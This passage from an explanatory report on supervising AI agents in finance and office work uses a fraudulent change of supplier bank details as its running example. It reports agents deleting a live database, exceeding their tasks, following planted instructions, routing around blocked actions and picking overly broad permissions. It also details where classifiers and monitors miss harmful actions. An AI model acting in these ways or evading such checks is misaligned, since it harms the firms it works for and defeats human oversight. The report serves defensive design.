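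People supervising an AI also have to react in time. *Task-State Governance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 37 people supervised a replay of an AI working on a screen. Their median time to intervene was 65.7 seconds with an ordinary chat interface and 85.3 seconds with a console designed to give them more control. That difference could easily be due to chance, but they trusted the console more. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database took nine seconds, so even an attentive supervisor might have been too late.

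Approving every input would avoid this delay but take far too long. People in Yan's experiment spent about eight seconds on each prompt. At that pace, approving all 12,000 inputs for 1,000 changes in the supplier portal would take almost 27 hours. Approving only the click on "Save" for each change would take a little over two hours.

Reviewing the finished work takes less time, but people miss errors there too. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of people checking Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that works in a browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company. In the first study, one task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the AI estimated the youth price because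 it couldn't find it, and only three participants noticed.

The last study compared the usual log of steps and screenshots with a display that also listed the task's requirements and the AI's assumptions. Participants judged 73% of results correctly with the usual log and 77% with the new display, a difference too small to mean much with so few people. But when they accepted a wrong result, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new display, compared with 3.6 with the usual log. The new display put a green tick beside each requirement the AI counted as met, even if it wasn't.

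Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, found similar overconfidence in 36 people reviewing a coding agent's work. Some of the code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. Participants found and fixed it in 28 of 71 cases. In 79% of the cases they missed, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. More experience with AI agents didn't help, although better programmers found more defects.

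Participants fixed 28% of these hidden defects in the first round and 51% in the second, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed. Practice may explain some of the improvement, but a firm that tests its clerks with planted errors should probably show them the results. The effect of seeing a single failure may not last. Participants fixed half of the hidden defects that came right after a task with a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

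### What an approval request should show

Many current approval prompts give people little information for judging an action. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that some prompts contain only the question "Allow this action?", while most prompts in real products show a raw command on a single line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found that uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of them. For example, approving the command "python3 setup.py" allows everything in the script, but the prompt doesn't show the script's contents.

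For the supplier's invoice, the equivalent would be "Allow update_supplier and schedule_payment?" A clerk could approve that a hundred times without learning anything about the payments. A better request would look like this:

| What the clerk needs to know | What the request shows | Where the software gets it |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Supplier 4471, with the company's full name | The finance system |
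| Amount | £18,400, for the invoice due on Friday | The payment call and the stored invoice |
| Change | The old account number beside the new one, 30917752 | The finance system and the update call |
| Origin of the bank details | An email received on Tuesday, with the sender's full address; no phone check recorded | The email system and the call record |
| Reversibility | The account number can be restored, but the money may be unrecoverable after payment | A rule written by the firm |

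The survey by Wu and colleagues gives this design some support. Developers who inspected the before-and-after differences in code were less likely to approve several sensitive types of action without close review. This is only a correlation, but showing the old and new account numbers together gives the clerk a similar comparison. The origin of the new number is probably the most important line, because all the other details could be correct in a fraud.

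The facts shown to the reviewer should come from the firm's own systems, because text planted in the email could have corrupted the AI's summary. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites work by Google DeepMind researchers, who expect attackers to exploit reviewers with harmless-looking summaries or wear them down with approval prompts. A green tick beside "bank details verified" would be especially dangerous if the AI had added it.

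The clerk also needs more choices than "Approve" and "Reject". For this payment, the most useful third button would be "Hold and ring the supplier". Participants in the first Magentic-UI study wanted to suggest an alternative when the system asked for approval. According to the Singapore document, Amazon's Bedrock Agents can let a person change an action's inputs before it runs.

Approval should cover only the exact change shown on the screen. If the AI later alters the account number or the amount, the software should ask again. In agentic mode, the software can compare the approved call with the one about to run. In computer-use mode, it has to read the supplier and account number from the portal's form immediately before the AI clicks "Save", and stop if they differ from what the clerk approved.

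An approval screen can't show whether the email is genuine, so the finance system could keep the "Approve" button disabled until the clerk enters whom they spoke to at the supplier and when. This would prevent a tired clerk from skipping the call by clicking too quickly, although a dishonest clerk could still invent one.

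## Which safeguards work without a person at every step?

People approve many harmful actions when an AI asks for permission, so firms also need software safeguards. The most dependable are fixed limits on what an AI can access. A second model can then judge the actions those limits allow, and automatic checks can compare the result with what the firm wanted.

### Limits that hold whatever the model decides

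A limit enforced by software, unlike an instruction, holds even when the model misreads the task, follows planted text or does more than it was asked. An instruction can easily be mistaken for such a limit. openJiuwen, a screen-based agent from Huawei, inspects the computer before each task through a command line that is supposed to be read-only. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Towards Hyper Agents for Long-Horizon Computer Use* that only the agent's instructions make it read-only, and that the software doesn't stop the agent from changing files.

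Hard limits are fairly easy to set on an API because each operation has a name. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes least privilege at five levels: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the inputs it may use, the data it gets back, and the authority it passes to other agents. For the supplier's email, a firm could withhold the operation that releases payments, let the agent submit a change only for supplier 4471, and return that supplier's account number without its contract. A helper agent that reads the email would get no finance tools.

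The finance system must also reject forbidden calls itself. If the firm only removes the payment operation from the agent's list, the agent's credential still authorizes payments, and any other program that obtains the credential can make them.

An agent that has to make payments needs a limit on each payment and a daily limit on the total sent to each recipient. A limit of £5,000 per payment would block a transfer of £18,400 to a thief, but not four transfers of £4,600. The payment system should keep the daily total, since an agent may miscount.

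Each agent also needs its own identity in the systems it uses. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the US, Canada, New Zealand and the UK, describes a hypothetical procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool the agent uses, inherits the agent's access and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because a trusted agent made the requests.

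A separate identity wouldn't prevent that attack, but it lets the firm give the agent fewer rights than a clerk has and switch it off without locking anyone else out. If five agents share one key, the firm has to stop all five to stop one, and no one can tell from the log which of them changed a supplier's record. Standards for agent identities are unfinished. The US government's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence is still collecting comments for its project on them, according to its *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for super intelligence).

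Short-lived credentials limit the damage from a stolen or forgotten key. New Business, a UK business site, recommends using temporary credentials where possible and ending any elevated access once the task is finished. If the token that PocketOS's agent found had expired when Crane finished his work on web domains, the agent couldn't have used it to delete anything. Expiry doesn't protect against mistakes made during the task, when the credential has to work.

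A sandbox restricts which files and servers an agent's programs can reach. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, sandboxed commands in Claude Code have no network access by default. Claude must list the servers a command needs, and an approved list gives access to those servers for that command only. The agent can still misuse any server on the list.

### The same limits on a screen

When an AI works through the screen, a website login usually lets it do everything the account's owner can do there, so most of these limits weaken or have to be applied elsewhere.

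| Limit | Finance system's API | Supplier portal's screen |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | The credential covers lookups and proposed changes, but not payments | The AI gets all the rights of the login, unless the portal offers a narrower account |
| Separate identity | The agent has its own account and key | The agent needs its own portal account, or its changes appear under the clerk's name |
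| Short-lived credential | The key expires after the task | The firm logs the browser out after the task |
| Spending cap | The payment system rejects larger amounts | The bank or card issuer has to enforce the cap if the portal can't |
| Sandbox | The agent's code can reach only the finance system | A separate browser holds only the portal login, but changes in the portal are still real |
| Allowed sites | The agent's code can connect only to listed servers | The browser opens only listed sites, but the AI can use every page on them |

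*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, a 2025 paper, similarly notes that designs for fine-grained access control don't suit some agents that work on computers, browsers and phones.

Controls can be coarse, as they are in Claude in Chrome, Anthropic's browser extension. According to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*, a user can choose to always allow actions on a site, but Claude may then take unintended actions across it. Administrators on business plans can restrict Claude to approved sites. That would keep the AI out of the clerk's email, which is valuable protection against planted text, but inside the portal the AI could still edit any supplier record that the clerk can.

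Anthropic also prohibits Claude from making financial transactions or permanent deletions in the browser, even with the user's permission, and requires it to get explicit permission before entering potentially sensitive information. Such rules can miss a change to a supplier's account number, which isn't a financial transaction even though it determines where the next payment goes.

Sometimes the AI must also choose on screen how much access to grant, such as access to one photo or the whole library. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Authority Drift*, tested whether the design of these options influences an agent's choice. They built a web application that changed how the options looked while keeping the task and permissions the same.

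When the design both highlighted and preselected the broadest permission, three agents still completed 98% to 100% of the simpler tasks, but they chose the narrowest sufficient permission only 12% to 40% of the time. With a neutral design, two of the same agents chose it 72% and 82% of the time. Nobody attacked the agents or planted any text. A firm that checked only whether tasks were completed would have missed the overly broad permissions.

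An instruction to grant as little as possible raised one agent's rate of correct choices from 26% to 68%. Adding a verifier worked much better. The agent listed the options as text, and the verifier, which never received the screenshot, decided which one the task required. If they disagreed, both reconsidered, and the verifier made the final decision. With this check, the three agents chose correctly 96% to 100% of the time. Two of them used fairly small open models, so larger models may be harder to steer. Even so, an administrator should set the AI's access before it starts work, wherever the software permits.

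### How auto mode judges an action

Fixed limits can't cover every case, because the same action may be right in one task and wrong in another. An agent may have to delete a temporary file on Monday, and the same command on Tuesday could destroy someone's only copy. The action classifier in Claude Code's auto mode tries to tell such cases apart. An action goes through up to five steps:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules. A "deny" rule blocks a matching action in every mode. Auto mode sets aside "allow" rules so broad that they would let Claude run any code it liked.
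2. An allowlist lets most read-only actions through, along with most edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and reverse with version control.
3. A fast filter looks at nearly everything else and gives a one-word answer, yes or no. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags the action, the classifier examines the same material again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.
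5. If the answer is still to block, Claude receives the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

The last step assumes a user is present. Anthropic originally ended unattended runs that reached either threshold. Under the current rules, the blocked action doesn't run, but Claude keeps working.

The classifier considers the effect of an action and whether the user authorised it. The actions it blocks by default include mass deletion of cloud storage, changes to live systems and sending sensitive data outside the trusted environment. The user can lift some blocks, but only by naming the specific action. For example, "You can force-push" doesn't authorise Claude to overwrite the history of a program's code, because it doesn't name the branch.

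In the original design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they can't lead the classifier to a bad decision, and removes tool results because they can contain planted instructions. The classifier doesn't need to read a malicious web page to recognise that the user never asked for passwords to be sent to a stranger. In tests, including the explanations and tool results made the classifier worse at catching overeager actions, while showing it only tool calls made it block actions that users had plainly requested. The current version also receives a file of the user's standing instructions, but no longer receives tool calls for simple lookups.

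In this design, the classifier can't check a change against the supplier's email. If the clerk writes "update the bank details as the email asks", the classifier receives that sentence and a call to change supplier 4471's account number to 30917752, but not the email or the old number. It would have little reason to block the change, since the clerk asked for it, and it can't tell whether the agent copied the number correctly.

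### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic tested the original version on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff, 52 real overeager actions and 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage makes the classifier somewhat less safe but cuts the number of harmless actions it blocks from 85 in 1,000 to four. Programmers would soon turn off a tool that interrupted them as often as the filter alone would, so Anthropic's choice makes sense for them. A finance department might prefer the stricter setting for changes to bank details, with a clerk checking every flagged request, because a missed fraud costs much more than a few extra phone calls.

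The 17% is about nine of the 52 actions. With so few cases, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly treated the action as one the user had agreed to. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of proposed code changes) hasn't agreed to let Claude overwrite the PR's history. Similarly, "sort out this invoice" doesn't authorise a change of bank details.

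Some of these figures may be out of date. The classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at the time and now uses Sonnet 5 by default. Anthropic has also strengthened it since, partly with help from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that tested it with synthetic attacks. After Anthropic gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository was public, its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%.

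At a 0.4% error rate, a session of 200 harmless actions has about a 55% chance of at least one mistaken block (1 − 0.996²⁰⁰), so it is important that Claude can carry on after a block. The software company Gusto found a block in about 10% of its sessions. Anthropic presents this as evidence that the classifier is useful, but mistaken blocks alone could explain it. At the same error rate, a session of only 26 harmless actions has a 10% chance of at least one mistaken block.

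### Results in real use

The classifier blocked far more of the planted commands than the 1,053 testers did. Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had requested the action. Harm counted as serious if it scored at least 7 out of 10, the level of deleting rows from a live database.

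Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Manual approval also did worse at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

This supports auto mode, but it doesn't show that switching to it cuts harm by more than half. Users often chose their own mode, and those who preferred manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also cover only flagged sessions. As a hypothetical example, if the safety systems flagged 100 of 10,000 manual sessions and 300 of 10,000 auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in about six manual sessions and seven auto mode sessions, despite auto mode's lower percentage among flagged sessions.

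Anthropic calls auto mode "not a drop-in replacement for careful human review on high-stakes infrastructure", and three customers described in *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) don't rely on its classifier for everything. An engineer at Gusto checks each tool call by hand when he works on live infrastructure. Engineers at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, block the most dangerous commands. A manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. All three are success stories that Anthropic chose to publish.

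A fixed "deny" rule is also safer than a request in the chat, because it stays in force when Claude Code shortens a long conversation. The classifier follows a user's instruction to wait for review before releasing new software, but Anthropic warns that this shortening can make it lose the instruction.

The published error rates are for Claude Code, where version control can reverse many mistakes. They may not hold in the other Claude apps that began switching to auto mode in late October 2026, where Claude may send emails or edit customer records, actions that are harder to undo. Enterprise plan administrators get an email before the change reaches them. For browser work that involves money, important files or messages in the user's name, Anthropic advises users to stay close and review what Claude does, or consider going back to manual approval.

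### One rule for every route to the same effect

An agent that can't make a payment through the API may still be able to make it on the bank's website, and it can use the supplier portal to get round a rule on changes of bank details. This can happen without an attack or any intention to get round the rule, because an agent that finds one route closed may try the next, as agents in earlier examples did when a tool failed.

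Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Cross-Interface Authorization for AI Computer-Use Agents*, propose a way to make one decision apply to every route. For a change to a supplier's bank details, it would work roughly like this:

1. The firm lists every way to make the change, such as the finance system's screens, its API and an import script, and confirms that each one passes through a common checkpoint.
2. Software translates each request into the same form: who wants to change what, for which supplier, and to which account number.
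3. One policy decides whether to allow the change. If it does, the software issues a single-use ticket for that route.
4. Immediately before the change takes effect, the software checks that the request, the permission and the supplier's record are still the same.
5. The finance system returns a receipt for what it actually saved.

The ticket is valid for only one route because two routes to the same change may have different side effects. For example, the API might replace only the account number, while the on-screen form also has a pre-ticked box that applies the new number to unpaid invoices. An AI that switches routes has to request a new ticket.

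The method also guards against the double payment of £36,800. If no receipt arrives, the software records the outcome as uncertain instead of failed. All attempts at the same payment share an identifier, so the payment system can reject a repeat even if it arrives by another route.

Zhu and Wang tested the method on 12 kinds of action, such as deleting a document, sending a message or recording an entry in a ledger. Each could be done through a graphical interface, typed commands, an API, a script or MCP (a common standard for connecting AI to tools), making 60 routes in total. They generated 1,732 scenarios and compared the full method with simpler controls.

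| Control | Scenarios judged correctly |
|---|---|
| Guard on the graphical interface only | 576 (33.3%) |
| One policy for all interfaces | 1,440 (83.1%) |
| Full method | 1,732 (100%) |

A shared policy fixed most of the problem and is also the easiest part to adopt. The policy failed in 292 scenarios, which were of three kinds. In 96, the AI used an approval for one route on another. In another 96, something relevant changed between approval and action. In the remaining 100, the AI read a confidential document and then sent its contents outside, two steps that looked acceptable separately.

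Zhu and Wang generated the scenarios to match the method's rules, so the perfect score shows that the method is consistent with those rules. It doesn't predict how many wrong payments the method would stop in an office. The percentages for the simpler controls also depend on how many scenarios of each kind Zhu and Wang included. The method protects only the routes that a firm has listed. Zhu and Wang haven't released their code or data.

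It also requires a check right next to the system that saves the change. The firm may be able to add one to its own finance system, but not to a supplier portal on another company's servers. For the portal, the firm could block the AI from the editing pages or have a clerk make the final click. Listing the routes is useful even without the rest of the method, because the firm may discover that the portal allows changes to bypass its approval rule.

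### Checking the record instead of the screenshot

A screenshot can't confirm what an application has saved, so openJiuwen lets the model read the saved file from disk and check its text, numbers and formatting. After most clicks and keystrokes, it also reports whether the input reached the right window and returns a new screenshot of that window. If an identical action has failed in the same way six times, the software blocks it from running again.

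Yu and colleagues tested openJiuwen on OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of 361 tasks in real desktop applications. It scored 93.5%, compared with 83.4% for Anthropic's own agent using the same model, Claude Opus 5. Some of the biggest gains were in tasks where success depended on the exact state of a file or program.

The software around the model clearly makes a large difference, but the test by Yu and colleagues doesn't show how much of it came from checking saved files. When they removed the checks after each action on 49 tasks, the score fell from 49 to 47. Neither loss resulted from a missing check, and a difference of two tasks is within normal variation between runs. The agent could also still read saved files. The checks had a clearer effect on cost. In the image editor, the agent cost 57% more without them because it kept requesting screenshots.

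One of the two failures shows a limit of any such check. The task was to convert uppercase text to lowercase, and the benchmark expected every capital letter to change. The agent converted only passages written entirely in capitals. It then read the saved file and confirmed that it had done so, but the check missed the error because it relied on the same misunderstanding of the task.

The same thing could happen with the supplier. If the AI saves account number 30917752, reads the record back and compares it with the email, the numbers match and the thief still gets the money. The firm should compare the record with a source that neither the email nor the AI could have altered. For example, before Friday's payment run, software could check every account number in the payment file against a list that staff have confirmed by phone, and hold any payment that doesn't match. This check works the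 same way whether a clerk, an API call or a click changed the record.

### Logs and automated monitoring

Suppose the firm has no such check, pays the thief, and finds out three weeks later when the real supplier complains. An auditor then has to reconstruct the run. A log that contains only "account number updated" would be little use. The auditor needs:

- the clerk's request and the email that contained the new number
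- the identity of the agent and the version of its model and instructions
- the rule, classifier decision or person that allowed the change
- the exact call, or the screenshots before and after the click on "Save"
- the old and new account numbers, with the finance system's own receipt
- any earlier attempts that failed or that a safeguard blocked.

With these records, the auditor could tell whether the AI misread a genuine email, correctly followed a fraudulent one, or changed the number without a request. Each problem needs a different fix. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends recording tool use and results in a form people can read, and denying agents write access to the logs. An agent that could edit its own log might damage the evidence by accident. Long chains of reasoning and repetitive records can also make the relevant entry hard to find.

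Someone or something also has to read the log. Anthropic had a record of the false homicide tip from the first day but didn't notice it for ten weeks. Automated monitoring is meant to shorten that delay. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors every tool-using run of GPT-6 Astra in its external deployment for signs of misaligned behaviour, using a system similar to its internal one. This takes significant computing power. Monitoring every run is an improvement on occasional sampling, but OpenAI gives no error rates in the overview.

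The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026, in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, that visible reasoning is becoming a weaker basis for monitoring. This makes records of what an AI did, and of what changed as a result, more important.

A vendor's monitor that looks for misaligned AI behavior may also miss supplier payment fraud. If a clerk tells an AI to follow a convincing email and it pays a thief, the AI is not misaligned, so the monitor may not raise an alarm. The firm needs its own alert for this, such as a message to the finance manager about any payment to a recently changed account number.

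## What do laws, official guidance and vendors' own rules ask of each mode?

Firms choose most of their safeguards themselves, because few binding rules on AI cover ordinary office work such as paying a supplier. The EU's AI Act requires oversight of certain uses of AI. Governments have published advice on agents, and vendors set their own conditions for computer use.

### What counts as high-risk in the EU

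The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of its oversight duties concern "high-risk" systems, which are either safety components of certain regulated products or systems used for purposes listed in Annex III. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* names biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, law enforcement and border management among those purposes. An ordinary company is most likely to fall under Annex III when it uses AI to select job applicants, decide on promotions or dismissals, monitor staff performance or check an individual's credit.

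Paying a supplier isn't on the high-risk list, so an AI could send £18,400 to a thief without its owner breaking any of the high-risk duties. Ranking job applicants is on the list, even if the AI doing it can't change any records. IBM's recruitment agent probably fell outside the list when it compared recruitment channels, because it wasn't evaluating anyone, but it would fall inside if it ranked the candidates.

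Neither kind of system has to meet these duties yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a regulation amending the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. It moved the start date for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the new dates cover sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the human oversight duties.

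*Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, lists transparency rules for AI that interacts directly with people among the duties that the delay does not affect. An AI that interviews job applicants by chat may therefore already have to make clear that it is an AI.

### Articles 14 and 26

Article 14 applies to the provider, the company that develops a high-risk system. The provider must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. Those people must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output, override it and stop it. How easily they can do this depends on the mode:

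| What the overseer must be able to do | Assistant | Agentic | Computer-use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice a malfunction | Compare the draft with its sources | Read the log of calls | Interpret screenshots or the application's own history |
| Disregard, override or reverse the output | Leave the draft unused | Hold the call before it runs, or undo it | Stop before the click on "Save", or re-enter the old values |
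| Stop the system in a safe state | Close the chat | Halt the run and check which calls took effect | Halt the session and check for half-finished forms |

Article 14 also names automation bias. The system must enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely on it too much, especially when it makes recommendations for people to act on. This is a modest requirement, because the survey of developers who use coding agents suggested that people who know about a risk don't necessarily check more carefully.

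Article 26 applies to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. The deployer must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must monitor the system, stop using it temporarily if the system presents a serious risk, and keep the logs under its control for at least six months. An employer must also tell workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at work.

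Article 26 requires human overseers to have authority. A junior recruiter who may comment on an AI's ranking but can't stop rejection emails from going out does not meet that requirement, though this arrangement is common.

### Do the duties depend on the use or the mode?

Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its purpose. The list of high-risk uses covers both an assistant that scores job applicants for a recruiter and an agent that scores and rejects them.

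The mode still matters in two ways. First, the Act exempts some Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, such as systems that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. An assistant that converts CVs to a common format might qualify, but an agent that decides who gets an interview would not. A system that profiles individuals never qualifies. Second, Article 14 requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and context, so an agent should generally have stronger oversight than an assistant doing the same job.

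The Act doesn't require a person to approve every action. Suppose an agent reads 3,000 job applications overnight, rejects 2,700 and emails those applicants. Reviewing the rejections at one minute each would take 45 hours. But if the recruiter doesn't see the results until morning, the right to override them is much less useful, because some applicants may already have accepted other jobs. A stop button would halt the remaining emails but wouldn't recall the ones already sent.

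The employer could let the agent finish the ranking but hold all the emails. A recruiter could then read the borderline cases and a random sample of clear rejections, and compare rejection rates between groups of applicants. This seems to fit Article 14 better than 2,700 hurried approvals or a stop button alone. Regulators can't enforce these duties before December 2027, so it is unclear how much sampling they will accept as effective oversight.

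### Guidance written for agents

Singapore published guidance specifically for agents in January 2026, and its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) has since revised it with feedback from more than 60 companies (IMDA, *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, 2026). Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*. The Australian Signals Directorate and five partner agencies, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, released joint guidance on 1 May (CISA, 2026).

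| | IMDA | The six cybersecurity agencies |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | For high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, plus limits that users set | Before actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse |
| Reversibility | One factor in deciding whether a task suits an agent | A higher priority than efficiency |
| Identity | A unique identity tied to a supervising agent, a person or a department | A unique identity with its own cryptographic keys |
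| Logging | Priority for high-risk actions, with logs that nobody can delete | Comprehensive logs, with a person reviewing any request to delete them |
| Computer use | Named as a separate type, with one case study | No separate treatment |

The two documents agree on most controls but differ on how far to trust agents. The cybersecurity agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. IMDA's document includes a case study of a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the HR director caps the total bank transfer and chooses which records the agent may use. The agent receives reference codes instead of salaries and account numbers, and secure hardware does the calculations and blocks anything outside the limits. The agencies would presumably still call payroll sensitive, but this design protects the company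 even if the agent misbehaves.

The agencies also recommend that a system's designers or operators, not the agent, decide when approval is necessary. This is easy to arrange for a named API operation such as "change bank details", but harder on a screen, where vendors often rely on the model to recognise that the next click needs confirmation. In the supplier portal, a firm could meet the recommendation by having separate software stop the AI for approval on every page that has a "Save" button.

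IMDA accepts that nobody can continuously oversee every agent workflow at scale. It recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take to respond. Very fast approvals are a useful warning sign of careless review. A high approval rate, such as the 97% of prompts that Claude Code's users approve, is weaker evidence. IMDA also recommends denying an action by default when the approval system fails or no supervisor is available, so a payment requested overnight with no supervisor on duty would wait.

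### Sorting tasks by reversibility

In another of IMDA's cases, Dayos, which sells business automation, turned such advice into rules. It scored each type of internal IT request on how bad a mistake would be, whether someone could undo it, and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Resolve the request with the user, subject to regular audits |
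| 30% | Changes to the chart of accounts, failed API connections | Diagnose the problem and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, releases to live systems | Nothing |

This is more practical than a single rule for the whole agent, but Dayos seems optimistic in treating everything in the first group as fully reversible. It can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, but someone may already have read the files. If an impostor asks for a password reset, an audit days later will probably come too late.

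IMDA notes that a computer-use agent can do whatever a person can with a computer and browser, but doesn't set out separate controls for it. Its case study describes tests by Google and three Singaporean government bodies. An agent that filled in applications for social assistance included irrelevant personal details in a significant number of cases, sometimes because it assumed that it had to use everything it had been given. Another agent, which tested chatbots, had trouble accurately reproducing long replies from screenshots and sometimes opened arbitrary web addresses when a malicious chatbot told it to. The case study helps a firm decide what to test, but it doesn't help the firm judge how much to trust the agent because it gives no error rates.

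### NIST's work on standards

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) describes two early documents: a request for information on agent security and a concept paper on agent identity and authorisation. Pillsbury's *NIST AI Agent Standards* reports that NIST's AI centre also planned sessions with the financial, healthcare and education sectors about the difficulties of deploying agents.

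All of these collect views from industry, so they don't give companies a list of actions to hold for approval or a test for whether an action is reversible. So far, they are useful mainly for their attention to identity. If common standards emerge, a supplier's portal might one day recognise that an AI is acting for a particular clerk, with fewer rights than the clerk.

### Loosening oversight in stages

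The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend "graduated autonomy", in which an organisation gives an agent more independence step by step while people keep overseeing it. In a hypothetical example, a clinic lets an AI prescribe acne creams from a short list without a doctor's visit. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions after they are made until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample.

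The first stage, step approval, is the only one in which the physician can stop a bad prescription before the patient receives it. It should reveal common mistakes, such as a habit of choosing too strong a treatment, but it may miss errors caused by missing information. If a patient doesn't mention an allergy and the physician sees only what the AI saw, both can make the same mistake.

In the second stage, the physician can find the same kinds of error but has to correct them after the fact. The larger number of patients makes rarer errors more likely to appear. If each patient's prescription has the same independent chance of being wrong, the chances of at least one error appearing are:

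| True error rate | In the first 100 patients | In the first 500 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 99% | Almost 100% |
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 39% |

A physician who finds no errors in 500 patients can be fairly confident that the error rate is below about 0.6%, assuming they would have recognised any error, but an error that affects one patient in 1,000 could still exist.

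The size of the sample determines what the third stage can detect. Suppose the AI treats 200 patients a week, two of them wrongly, and the physician checks 20 at random. The chance that the sample includes either error is about 19%, so it would take about five weeks on average to find one. By then, about ten patients would have received a wrong prescription. But if an update to the model made 20 prescriptions a week wrong, the first sample after the update would include at least one of them about 89% of the time. A weekly sample of this size would therefore usually detect a sudden deterioration but could miss rare mistakes for weeks.

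That may be reasonable for acne creams, since most harm from a poorly chosen one should be mild and a patient can stop using it. The same stages would be much less suitable for changes to suppliers' bank details. If one request in 1,000 is fraudulent, a firm has about a 61% chance of seeing no fraud in its first 500 requests. It might then relax its checks without having tested them on a fraud, and later find one in a weekly sample after the money has gone.

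The cybersecurity agencies also advise organisations to reduce an agent's autonomy again after failures. IMDA suggests that a model update should trigger a full governance review. A firm that loosens oversight in stages should adopt both conditions, because 500 good decisions by one model are limited evidence of how well its replacement will decide.

### Vendors' conditions for computer use

Vendors promote computer use for office work but have warned customers against some uses. In the developer documentation for its 2025 computer-use model, Google advised against tasks that involve critical decisions or sensitive data, or where serious errors could not be corrected. In its 2025 documentation, OpenAI discouraged developers from trusting its preview model with high-stakes tasks or in fully logged-in environments. Anthropic's *Computer use tool* page recommends using a separate virtual machine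 with few privileges and keeping login details away from the model.

Taken literally, this advice would rule out using the supplier portal, because the AI has to log in. The newer business products are built for such work, and the models have become much more careful since 2025. Still, a firm shouldn't assume that a vendor considers a task suitable just because its product can do it.

The vendors also divide the decisions differently:

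| Vendor | Where a person has to step in | What the customer can restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude in Chrome asks before entering potentially sensitive information, and may not make financial transactions or permanent deletions at all | Whether the feature is on, and which sites it can use |
| OpenAI | The model asks before high-impact actions | Approved sites and desktop applications, and required confirmations |
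| Google (for developers) | The software can mark an action as needing confirmation, which developers may not bypass | Which types of screen action the model can use |
| Microsoft Copilot Studio | A named reviewer can respond when the agent flags a problem | Approved websites and desktop applications |

A rule in the finance system is more reliable than any of these for the change of bank details, because the confirmations mostly depend on software identifying this click on "Save" as important.

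Vendors have also released products before audit logs covered them. When Anthropic brought Cowork to business plans in early 2026, it warned that Cowork's activity didn't appear in audit logs or compliance exports and advised against using it for regulated work. OpenAI gave a similar warning about compliance logs when it released its Atlas browser in October 2025. Microsoft has since added replays of computer-use sessions with screenshots. These features change quickly, so before a firm relies on a log, it should have the AI edit a test supplier record and check whether an auditor could reconstruct the change.

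### May an AI use another company's website?

An API's owner largely settles permission in advance by issuing a key and setting conditions for its use. But a supplier that gave a clerk a login to its web portal may never have agreed to let an AI use it.

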